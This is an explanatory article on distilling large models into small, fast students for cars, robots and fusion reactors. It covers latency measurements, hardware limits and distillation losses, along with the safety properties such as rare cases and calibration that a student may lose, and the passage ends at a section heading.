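# Distilling large models for millisecond response times: what the small model keeps and what it may lose in safety

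## What is distillation, and why do fast systems need it?

Knowledge distillation, usually shortened to distillation, is a method of training a small machine-learning model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Developers use it when a large model does a job well but is too slow, or needs too much hardware, to run where it is needed, such as in a car or on a factory line.

A model of this kind is a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a probability for each type of object or a path for the next few seconds. The calculation contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Each later run takes time and energy, generally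 more for a larger model, because the processor must fetch the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them.

The chipmaker NVIDIA presents its driving model Alpamayo 1.5, whose weights fill 22 gigabytes, as a teacher. It runs in a data center and labels driving data with trajectories and written reasoning, and smaller models for the car then train on those labels. The robotaxi company Waymo describes a similar arrangement in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its teacher models are too big to make decisions on the vehicle in real time. Waymo writes that its student models retain the teachers' superior performance, but gives no figures comparing the two.

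General-purpose models can take many seconds to respond. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot. The median wait for a new driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds with Claude Fable 5.1. Even with Astra and at very low speed, the car typically rolled about 4 meters between the camera image and the command based on it.

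### From ensembles to soft targets

Distillation means training a student model on a trained teacher's outputs, or on features from inside the teacher, often together with ordinary labels. An ordinary label gives only the right answer, such as "BMW" for a picture of a car. The teacher gives a probability for every possible answer, and even the small probabilities carry information. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a model may have only a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that this chance is still many times greater than the chance of mistaking it for a carrot. A student trained on all these probabilities, known as soft targets, therefore learns something about which things resemble each other.

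The idea of distillation predates the term. Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, trained one network to approximate an ensemble, a group of models that pool their answers. Ensembles tend to be accurate, but they take up a lot of storage. In 2006, Cristian Buciluǎ, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil worked on the same problem, which they called "model compression". They ran large amounts of unlabeled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores and trained a single small network to reproduce them. Ba and Caruana later wrote in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

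In Ba and Caruana's 2014 experiments on the TIMIT speech benchmark, a shallow network with about 12 million parameters got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong after training on the ordinary labels. A shallow network of about the same size got 21.6% wrong after learning to imitate an ensemble of nine deeper networks, which itself got 18.5% wrong. So the small network could hold a better solution than ordinary training found. Distillation exploits the possibility that a network needs to be large to find a solution but not to hold it.

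Hinton and colleagues gave the method its present name and a more general form, with an adjustable setting that controls how soft the targets are. They also argued for it on practical grounds, because training can use a huge amount of computation and need not happen in real time, whereas a product with many users faces strict limits on response time and computing power. In one test, they trained ten copies of a speech model similar to the one behind Android voice search. Pooling the ten raised the share of audio frames classified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single distilled model, no bigger than any of the ten, reached 60.8%.

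Distillation is one of several compression methods, which reduce the computing resources a model needs to run. Quantization stores each number with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32, so the processor moves less data. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of weights, that contribute little to the output. Both methods shrink the large model itself, while a distilled student can have a quite different design.

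Engineers often combine these methods. *PDNet* (2026), a system that recognizes assembly workers' actions in real time, first prunes a video network and then uses distillation to recover the accuracy lost in pruning. *Compact LLM Deployment and World Model Assisted Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026) does the same with a language model, using the full-size original to teach the pruned copy. Engineers can also distill first and quantize afterwards. The order matters, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes, because each step can change which functions the model can represent, and so which training settings suit it. If a model has gone through two or three of these steps, a safety test of the finished product cannot show which step caused a failure.

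### Latency, deadlines and closed loops

Latency is the time between an input and the system's response. A moving machine keeps traveling during that time, and a car at 108 kilometers per hour covers 3 meters every 100 milliseconds. Designers therefore set a latency budget, the longest latency they will allow. A response that exceeds the budget is a deadline miss. The harm from a miss depends on the machine. A late video frame is a nuisance, but Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, found that a leading driving model collided on 80 to 90% of simulated routes when they set the deadline below the model's latency.

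Average latency is a poor guide to how often a system misses its deadline, so engineers also report the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 of every 100 responses arrive. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013), a paper about web services, describes a hypothetical server that typically answers in 10 milliseconds but has a 99th-percentile latency of one second. If one response in a hundred takes a second and the rest take 10 milliseconds, the average is about 20 milliseconds, well within a 50-millisecond deadline. But a car that called this server ten times a second would miss that deadline about once every ten seconds. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a safety appraisal of language models in vehicles, reports the spread of the slowest responses as well as the mean. A smaller model shortens the calculation but doesn't reduce delays caused by a late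 camera image or by other programs competing for the same processor.

Cars and robots also operate in a closed loop, where the model's actions change the inputs it receives next. On the road, a small steering error moves the car, the next image shows the road from a slightly different angle, and a few such errors in a row can lead to situations that the training data never covered. Tests on recorded images don't reveal this problem because a wrong answer on one image has no effect on the next, so good results on them are weaker evidence than they seem.

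### What an average can leave out

A student that answers in time and nearly matches its teacher's average accuracy sounds like a bargain. Whether it is one depends on four kinds of safety-relevant behavior that average accuracy measures badly or not at all:

- Performance in rare cases, which seldom occur in training or use but may matter a great deal when they do.
- Robustness, meaning how well the model holds up when its inputs change (fog, a new city, a different camera) or when somebody alters them on purpose to cause an error.
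- Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. A system that slows down or asks for help when confidence is low depends on this.
- Trained refusals, the tendency of a language model to decline harmful requests, which developers usually instill in a separate stage of training.

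Suppose a teacher and its student, both driving models, are tested on 10,000 scenes that call for braking. In 9,990 of them the obstacle is an ordinary car, and in the other ten it is an overturned lorry lying across the road. The teacher brakes in time for 9,890 of the cars and nine of the lorries, so it scores 98.99%. The student brakes in time for 9,900 of the cars but only three of the lorries, and it scores 99.03%. Anyone who looked only at the average would pick the student, even though it hits seven lorries and the teacher hits one.

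Those numbers are invented, but Hinton and colleagues produced a real effect of this sort in a deliberately extreme experiment. They distilled a network that recognizes handwritten digits and removed every 3 from the student's training images. On the standard test of 10,000 digits, the student made 206 errors, or about 2%. Of these, 133 were on the test's 1,010 threes, so the student got 13% of the threes wrong but less than 1% of the other digits.

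Most of the errors came from the student's built-in bias towards or against answering "3", a single number that was far too low. When the researchers raised it, errors on threes fell from 133 to 14. The teacher's soft targets on other digits had given the student most of what it needed to recognize a 3. The repair was easy because the researchers knew which class was missing and had a thousand labeled examples for tuning the correction. But nobody has a complete list of the strange things that can turn up on a road. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle that leaves the lanes physically clear, where the right response may be to turn around. The company relies on a large vision-language component of its main model to understand such scenes. Engineers could learn almost nothing from a student's average score about whether it kept that understanding after distillation.

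### Three comparisons

When we say that distillation "loses" some ability, we could be comparing the student with any of three models: the teacher, the undistilled student or the starting student. The undistilled student has the same size and design as the student but trained on the same data without a teacher. In the lorry example, suppose it brakes for one lorry in ten. Suppose also that the student was already a trained small driving model before distillation. That model is the starting student, and it braked for six lorries in ten.

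| Student compared with | Question it answers | Lorries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | What does the system give up by running the small model instead of the large one? | 3 against 9, a loss |
| Undistilled student | At this size, does having a teacher help or hurt? | 3 against 1, a gain |
| Starting student | Did distillation damage something the small model could already do? | 3 against 6, a loss |

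All three verdicts are correct, and they call for different actions. The loss against the teacher matters to anyone who ran safety tests on the large model and then installed the small one, because it shows how far those tests still apply. It doesn't show that distillation is at fault, since the undistilled student does even worse here, which points to the student's small size or the scarcity of lorries in the data as the cause. The loss against the starting student is evidence of a problem with the distillation run, and the engineers might fix it by adding examples of lorries to the data on which the student learns to imitate the teacher.

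Published work most often compares the distilled student with its teacher, and quite often with an undistilled student. In the digit experiment with all ten digits present, the teacher made 67 errors, the distilled student 74 and the undistilled student 146. The undistilled student had trained without any regularization, the standard techniques that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely, so ordinary good practice might have closed some of the gap between the two students.

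Distillation made a larger difference in a recent driving study. In *RT-VLA*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) distilled a driving model that also produces language and tested it on 220 simulated routes, scoring progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The teacher scored 85.1, the student 85.2 and the undistilled student 34.1. Without a teacher, a model of that size mostly could not drive the routes. The similar scores of student and teacher are harder to interpret, since two models can reach the same average while failing on different routes.

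Comparisons between the distilled student and the same model before distillation are rarer, partly because they are not always possible. A student that begins with random weights has no earlier abilities to lose. If the student is a pruned copy of the teacher, pruning has already damaged it, so distillation should be expected to improve it. The comparison matters most when the student was already a finished model, such as a small language model that had learned to refuse harmful requests.

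*RT-VLA* includes no such comparison. The closest one in recent driving research involves fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, here without a teacher. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang and colleagues used a model called LTF to drive a full-scale vehicle along a 143-meter route, and it reached the end on all five trips. They then fine-tuned it on 2,667 local samples. Its error on held-out recordings fell, and the offline monitors meant to catch damage raised no alarm. In closed-loop driving, however, the fine-tuned model drifted out of its lane on both of its trips. Only this on-road comparison with the original model revealed the loss. Two trips are very few, though, and the cause may be specific to that training run.

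## Where do the milliseconds go, and how many does a smaller model save?

A student with a tenth of its teacher's weights is rarely ten times as fast. *Offline Semantic Guidance for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student with 158 million weights that learned from OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion. On the same desktop graphics card, the student took 80 milliseconds per step and the teacher took 262, so a model about 44 times smaller was only 3.3 times as fast. We can see why by following one call to such a model from the camera image to the command.

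### One call, from image to command

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model: it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. These models work on tokens, which are small pieces of text, image or movement represented as numbers. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a call into six stages and a remainder. They timed each stage for GR00T N1.7, which has 3.1 billion weights, on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer NVIDIA sells for use inside robots.

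| Stage | What happens | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The main processor (CPU) resizes the images and turns the instruction into tokens | 14.2 |
| Copying | The inputs move to where the graphics processor (GPU) can use them | 1.0 |
| Vision encoding | The GPU turns the images into tokens | 19.6 |
| Prefill | The language model processes all the image and text tokens together | 19.4 |
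| Action generation | The model produces the movements in several steps, one after another | 67.7 |
| Postprocessing | The CPU converts the result into the robot's units | 0.2 |
| Remainder | Delays between the stages | 1.2 |

The total is about 123 milliseconds. A student with a smaller language model would shorten the prefill and perhaps the action generation, but not the preprocessing. Even if action generation took no time, this call would still take 55 milliseconds.

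### Two lower bounds on time

In every GPU stage, the processor does arithmetic and reads weights from memory. If a stage needs F arithmetic operations and the processor can do at most P per second, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds. If the stage reads W bytes of weights and the memory delivers at most B bytes per second, the reading takes at least W/B seconds. The processor can do both at once, so the lower bound on the stage's time is the larger of F/P and W/B.

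The Jetson AGX Thor can do up to 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its memory delivers up to 273 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 14 gigabytes, so reading the weights once takes 14/273 of a second, or about 51 milliseconds. To produce one token, the model does roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 14 billion in all. Those operations take about 0.05 milliseconds, just over a thousandth of the time needed to read the weights.

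Many robot models generate movements the way a chatbot generates text, one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to read all the weights again for each one. Suppose a command consists of seven tokens (three for the direction of movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and the robot needs 20 commands per second. The latency budget is then 50 milliseconds per command.

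| Model | One token | Seven tokens | Within 50 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 16 bits | 51 ms | 359 ms | No |
| 7 billion weights, 4 bits | 13 ms | 90 ms | No |
| 0.5 billion weights, 16 bits | 3.7 ms | 26 ms | Yes |
| 0.5 billion weights, 4 bits | 0.9 ms | 6 ms | Yes |

On these figures, a student model looks like the obvious choice. The large model uses the whole time budget on its first token, and storing its weights in 4 bits doesn't make it fast enough.

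During prefill, the GPU reads the weights once for all the input tokens. With 500 input tokens, the arithmetic for the 7-billion-weight model takes about 27 milliseconds, less than the 51 milliseconds needed to read the weights, so the lower bound is the same as for one output token. The time therefore depends much more on the number of passes through the weights than on the number of tokens in each pass. The first output token comes out of the prefill, so a seven-token command needs seven passes in all.

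Real systems can be far slower than these bounds. *ActionFlow* (Dai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenVLA produces only about three commands per second on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older board, even with 4-bit weights. The paper attributes part of the delay to the thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, that the software launches one by one, with idle time in between. Very small models have such delays too. *LiteVLA-Edge* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with only 256 million 4-bit weights on an Orin board and limited its output to 12 tokens. Reading the weights 12 times should take well under 20 milliseconds, but the average call took 150.5 milliseconds, three times the 50-millisecond budget.

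### What VLA-HWBench found

Xu and colleagues tested 18 openly available robot models, all from 2025 or 2026, on the Jetson AGX Thor and on a comparable AMD computer. One model has two ways of generating actions, so there were 19 configurations. All processed the same input from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. After 20 warm-up calls, the researchers timed between 20 and 100 calls and took the median. They first ran every model on its released software, with optional speed-ups switched off.

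The median latency on the Jetson ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, an 82-fold difference. On the AMD computer the difference was 157-fold. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variance in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD computer (with both on logarithmic scales). GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 are similar in size, at 3.1 and 3.8 billion weights, but VLA-0 took 53 times as long. VLA-0 writes its movements as decimal numbers, which took 208 tokens and 99% of the call's time.

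Generating actions takes roughly N × t, where N is the number of sequential steps and t is the time per step. In VLA-0, N is the number of tokens. Other models generate a series of movements at once by denoising, which starts from random numbers and refines them over a fixed number of steps, often about ten. A third group produces all the action tokens in a single pass, so N is one. Action generation was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson.

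Size does affect latency when the number of steps is the same, but less than proportionally. The 9% comes from comparing models with very different designs. A developer who distills a model often keeps much of the design and changes the size, so a fairer comparison for that purpose is between OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter, which both generate their actions in a single pass. OpenVLA-OFT has 5.2 times as many weights as VLA-Adapter and took 2.7 times as long.

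Inefficient software can hide even that benefit. SmolVLA has 0.45 billion weights and π0.5 has 4.1 billion, but on the released software one denoising step took about 14.5 milliseconds in both, probably because most of the time went to launching kernels. With a compiler that lets the GPU run a long series of kernels after a single launch, a step took 2.7 milliseconds in SmolVLA and 6.5 in π0.5.

Software changes also cut latency substantially without a student model. The researchers reduced π0.5's latency from 318 to 44 milliseconds by compiling it, moving it to specialized software with fused kernels (several small GPU programs merged into one) and storing many of its weights in 4 bits. GR00T N1.7's latency fell from 119 to 46 milliseconds. Fused kernels and 4-bit weights together made the two models 2.6 to 2.9 times faster than compiling alone. As of October 2026, such software existed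 only for these two of the 18 models, and only on the Jetson. It also changed the models' movements. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of movements point in the same direction, π0.5 scored as low as 0.93 against its 16-bit version when it used 4-bit weights, but never below 0.998 with 8-bit weights. Storing weights in fewer bits (quantization) therefore needs its own safety tests, as distillation does.

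After these changes, a denoising step in π0.5 took 1.9 milliseconds, against a lower bound of 1.2 milliseconds for reading its weights. So the simple arithmetic is a decent guide to latency once the software is efficient. But the stages that nobody had sped up now took up a larger share of each call. In GR00T N1.7, preprocessing grew from 12% to 39% of the total time.

Ten of the 19 configurations generated at least 20 actions per second on the Jetson, the rate at which LIBERO's simulated robot carries them out. Most of the ten took well over 50 milliseconds per call but kept up by generating many actions at a time. On its released software, π0.5 took 405 milliseconds to generate 50 actions, or about 8 milliseconds each. In its LIBERO setup, however, the robot spends 2.5 seconds carrying out all 50 before the model receives a new image. That delay may be fine when the robot is putting a cup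 on a shelf, but it is long if a person reaches for the same cup.

### Fewer weights or fewer steps?

In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) pruned the language part of two robot models to various sizes and used the originals as teachers to restore the lost ability. For one of them, CogACT, removing 72% of the language part's weights cut latency from 129 to 85 milliseconds. Removing 81% did not cut it further, because the model still ran its ten denoising steps, which set a minimum latency.

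The second model, OpenVLA-OFT, was only 1.18 times faster after losing 81% of the weights in its language part. The researchers had narrowed each layer but kept the same number of layers, which run one after another. When they removed whole layers instead, the model became 1.31 to 1.66 times faster but failed more tasks than a narrowed model of the same size.

These tests of OpenVLA-OFT used an H100, a powerful data-center GPU. On the robot's own Jetson Thor, a student with 72% fewer weights in its language part cut latency from 362 to 162 milliseconds, a 2.2-fold speed-up, compared with 1.16-fold on the H100 for the same amount of pruning. Pruning presumably removes a larger share of the computing time on the weaker chip. The H100 test underestimated the speed-up on the robot, so data-center tests may be a poor way to predict it.

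Removing layers from a model can make it faster than a much smaller one. In *Shallow-π*, Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026) distilled 18-layer robot models into six-layer students. On a Jetson Orin, this cut latency from 364 to 110 milliseconds, while the smaller SmolVLA took 230. On an H100, the six-layer student did more than twice as much arithmetic as SmolVLA but finished in 10.5 milliseconds, compared with 26 for SmolVLA. SmolVLA's arithmetic is spread over more layers, and the action part of the model runs through its layers again at every denoising step.

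Distillation can also reduce the number of steps. In *Habilis-β* (2026), a student learned to reach in two steps the result its teacher reaches in ten or more. π0.5's released software takes 14.7 milliseconds per step, so going from ten steps to two would save about 118 milliseconds without making the model smaller. Developers can shorten the earlier stages too. In *RT-VLA*, Huang and colleagues built a driving student that has a more efficient vision encoder than its teacher and works from the front camera's image.

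Shrinking a model helps most when the GPU spends most of the call reading weights or doing arithmetic, as it does with a large model on a modest chip with efficient software. Cutting steps helps more when the model repeats a short calculation many times, or when each step has a fixed overhead. In the example at 273 gigabytes per second, the 0.5-billion-weight student needed 26 milliseconds for seven passes. The 7-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights would need about 13 milliseconds if it could produce the whole command in one pass. However, Dai and colleagues note that teaching a model to generate its actions in parallel takes extensive retraining and may reduce performance somewhat.

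### Control in microseconds

Some machines must respond a thousand times faster. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called plasma, in place. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds or less, so the control system must measure it and adjust the magnets thousands of times per second.

At the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a physics code called LIUQE calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. It solves a force-balance equation by repeatedly improving a guess. Even a simplified real-time version takes up to about half a millisecond, so it can update the shape control only 1,000 times per second. Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model*, trained a small neural network to reproduce LIUQE's results on about 10,000 plasma experiments. The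 network takes 78 microseconds on one CPU core, and a still smaller version takes 20. Both are fast enough for 10,000 updates per second, which allows 100 microseconds per update.

This network imitates a physics code, not a larger neural network, so it isn't a student in the sense used so far, but it likewise uses the slow calculation for training and runs a fast imitation afterwards. On 14 experiments the network had not seen, its estimates of magnetic flux were closer to those of the full LIUQE code than the real-time version's were, and its estimates of the magnetic field were slightly further off. The full code also supplied the training targets, so this shows how well the network copies LIUQE, which is not quite the same as how well it describes the plasma. On the real machine, the network has so far only run alongside the controller without steering anything. Grandin and colleagues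 tested it in closed loop only in simulation and warn it may fail on plasma shapes unlike those in its training data.

The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego uses a neural network to forecast bursts of energy from the edge of the plasma, which can damage the device. Dave, Joung and colleagues (2026), in *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Diagnostics at DIII-D Using the SLAC Neural Network Library*, put the network on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange to suit one calculation. The network has only about 41,000 weights, and its input is a 48-microsecond window of signals from 16 sensors. It produces an answer in 4.4 microseconds according to the paper's introduction, or 5.28 according to a report from the chip-design software. But ordinary software on a CPU first handles the sensor data and delivers them in blocks of 18 windows, which adds a delay that a faster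 network would do little to reduce.

A GPU can slow down models this small. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2026) timed eleven DIII-D models with between 3,000 and 8 million weights. On a single CPU core, the smallest ran within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles. On an A100, a data-center GPU, it took 28 microseconds, because copying the data and launching the calculation take a fixed amount of time however small the network is. Of the models that could run on the CPU core, all those with up to about 185,000 weights ran faster there than on the GPU.

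### Why the slowest response matters most

Most of the latencies above are medians or averages, which are of little use for predicting missed deadlines. If a response is late, the machine carries on with an old command or none. Engineers can often compensate for a constant delay, for example by predicting where the car will be 80 milliseconds from now. This is much harder when nobody knows in advance which response will take 80 milliseconds and which will take 300.

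Even the 99th percentile is too loose a standard for a fast controller. At 1,000 cycles per second, a system that meets its deadline 99% of the time misses it ten times a second. Chen and colleagues therefore also reported the slowest cycle and the number of missed deadlines.

One of their tests shows how little a model's speed can matter. A network that estimates conditions inside the plasma had to finish within 1 millisecond. It never took more than 0.34 milliseconds on an otherwise idle CPU core, but when the researchers ran four other busy programs on the same core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. They then gave the same network real-time priority, which lets it interrupt ordinary programs, and it missed none with all four programs still running.

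Models that share a GPU can also delay each other, because a small model's calculation may have to wait for a large one's to finish. Every model met its deadlines when it ran alone on the A100, but when all of them shared it, 8.8% of the responses due every millisecond came late. Merging the models that run at the same rate into a single program solved this, but each response then took about 0.82 milliseconds, four times the limit at DIII-D for predicting the energy bursts.

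Much of the variation in response time comes from software outside the model. *Bridging the gap* (2025) reports that early neural-network controllers at DIII-D had uneven timing because the code around the network stored up data and took different paths in different situations. Simplifying that code made the timing consistent. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) run the whole loop on the GPU. Normally, the CPU detects each new camera frame, starts the GPU's work and waits for the result, and other tasks can interrupt it at any point. Taking the CPU out of the loop cut the variation in total delay from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds in a test with a camera and a display.

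How much latency varies also depends on the model's design. A model that always runs ten denoising steps does about the same amount of work each time, while the work changes from call to call if the model generates a varying number of tokens. Xu and colleagues ran each configuration on 24 frames from one task. For one that generates its actions token by token, the gap between the fastest and slowest frames was 122% of the median latency. A student with a fixed number of steps would remove this source of variation, but it could still be too slow. The slowest of 300 calls to Williams and colleagues' small model took 151.0 milliseconds, only half a millisecond more than the average, and every call would have missed a 50-millisecond deadline.

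A system can respond more slowly in use than it ever did in a test. Chen and colleagues' runs lasted 20 seconds, or 20,000 cycles at the highest rate. A car that calls its model 20 times per second makes that many calls in 17 minutes, so a run without long delays is weak evidence against a delay that occurs once a day.

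## How does a small model learn from a large one?

A small model is fast by design, but it must be trained to be useful. Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures the error in the model's outputs. In distillation, the loss also depends on how far those outputs are from those of the large model, called the teacher.

### The standard loss

A model that classifies images first computes a score for each possible answer. These scores, called logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

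pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's logit for answer i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum covers every possible answer. T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between the logits, so the probabilities come out more even. Suppose the teacher receives a picture of a lorry and there are three possible answers:

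| Answer | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 6 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Bus | 4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The student has its own logits, zᵢ, and the same formula turns them into probabilities qᵢ. The standard loss, which Hinton and colleagues introduced, is a weighted sum of two terms:

L = α × CE(y, q(1)) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(p(T) ‖ q(T))

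- y is the true label, here "lorry".
- q(1) stands for the student's probabilities at temperature 1, while p(T) and q(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at a higher temperature T.
- CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the true label. It is zero if that probability is 1.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ). It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise.
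- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the true labels count. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the labels had much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.
- T² keeps the balance between the two terms roughly the same when an engineer changes the temperature.

Without the factor of T², raising the temperature would shift the balance between the KL term and the rest of the loss. Training changes each logit in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which for the KL term is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where q and p are the student's and teacher's probabilities. A higher temperature increases the divisor and brings p and q closer together, so at high temperatures the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². For a student with logits of 6 for the lorry, 1 for the bus and 4 for the bicycle, the size of the bus gradient is 0.042 at a temperature of 4 and 0.013 at a temperature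 of 8. Multiplying these by T² gives 0.68 and 0.84.

The teacher's smaller probabilities contain information that the true label lacks. This student gives "lorry" a probability of 0.88, just as the teacher does, so its cross-entropy is 0.13. Its cross-entropy would be the same if it had ranked the bus above the bicycle, since the true label contains no information about either. The KL term, however, is 2.03 at a temperature of 4 (including the factor of 16), and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. So a picture of a lorry also teaches the student that lorries look more like buses than like bicycles. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that the probabilities can also describe the particular picture, since high values for several answers may mean that the image lies close to the boundary between them.

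Without a raised temperature, much of this information would have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities are reversed. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small hardly change the loss. At a temperature of 20, their student learned to handle shifted digits from a teacher trained on images moved by up to two pixels, although the student's own training images contained no such shifts.

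The best temperature depends on the size of the student. As T grows, the KL term approaches a squared difference between the two models' logits, so even very unlikely answers count. The teacher's logits for those answers may be mostly noise. Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of their two hidden layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better, probably because such a small network benefits from ignoring the least likely answers. Training minimizes the average of L over all examples, so rare cases have little influence on the result at any temperature.

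### The main variants

Engineers have changed almost every part of this method, including the inputs the student trains on and what it has to match.

| Variant | Training input | Training signal | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Ordinary training data | Numbers from the teacher's inner layers | A narrow student cannot reproduce them |
| Top-k targets | Ordinary training data | Only the teacher's k highest probabilities | The student becomes overconfident |
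| Reverse KL | Any of the inputs listed here | The teacher's probabilities, with a different penalty | The student drops valid alternatives |
| Few-step planner | Recorded paths with added noise | The teacher's denoising steps | Plans get worse if one step has to do everything |
| Teacher's answers | Prompts and the teacher's text so far | The next token the teacher wrote | Errors build up when the student continues its own text |
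| On-policy distillation | Text or situations the student produces | The teacher's probabilities or actions there | The teacher gives poor guidance in situations it would rarely reach |

Feature matching goes back to *FitNets* (2014), which used a teacher's middle layers as hints for training thinner and deeper students. The layers of the two models usually differ in width, so engineers add a small trainable converter between them and penalize the squared difference. They can remove the converter after training, so it adds no latency. *RT-VLA*'s driving student learned from the teacher's image features, the inner features it uses for planning, its predicted path and its text probabilities. For robot arms, *ActDistill* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matched features and movements layer by layer and trained the student to skip layers that a given task did not need. This cut computation by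 more than half and made the model up to 1.67 times faster.

Copying features can also do harm. *Distillation Dynamics* (2025) reports that small vision transformers, which process an image as a series of tokens, got worse when they had to copy a large teacher's late layers. According to *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (2025), the teacher's features for any single image are simple enough for a narrow student, but those features vary along different directions from image to image, so one fixed converter cannot fit them all. Both papers find that copying features works more reliably in convolutional networks, an older design. *Distillation Dynamics* attributes this to their more compact features, but *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* finds a similar pattern of features in both designs and notes that the usual convolutional teachers and students have final layers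 of the same width. If that is right, the difference in width between teacher and student matters more than the type of network.

### Keeping only the top probabilities

At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing all these probabilities for a trillion tokens of training text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Engineers therefore often store only the k highest probabilities.

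Keeping only the teacher's k most likely tokens distorts what the student learns. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.3 over thousands of others. If k is 2, training pushes the student's probability for all the others towards zero and raises the top two to 0.5/0.7 and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71 and 0.29. The student therefore learns to be 71% confident in a token to which the teacher gave only 50%.

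Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect on students with 300 million weights. With k = 3, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a student trained on all the probabilities and 1.2 for one trained without a teacher. Students with k of 25 or less also predicted text worse than the student without a teacher. The researchers fixed the problem by randomly choosing which tokens to store, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so that unlikely tokens sometimes appear and the targets are right on average. With about 12 tokens per position, a student trained this way matched the one trained on all the probabilities, and its confidence gap was 0.8 points.

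### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard loss uses forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), which is large if the student gives a low probability to an output that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), is large if the student gives a high probability to an output that is unlikely under the teacher. If the student can copy the teacher exactly, both are zero and the choice hardly matters, but a small student often can't.

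Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the teacher is equally likely to pass it on the left or the right. The student is too simple to represent this choice and can manage only one of the two approximations below.

| Model | Left | Straight on | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

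Forward KL favors student A, which covers both of the teacher's options but drives into the obstacle a third of the time. Reverse KL favors student B, which is much safer here but has almost lost the option of passing on the right. Student B would need that option if a cyclist were on the left.

The same trade-off applies to language models. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that forward KL can lead a small student to produce text its teacher would almost never write, including made-up facts. In their tests, reverse KL often gave better but less varied text, and the best choice depended on the task.

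### Fewer denoising steps

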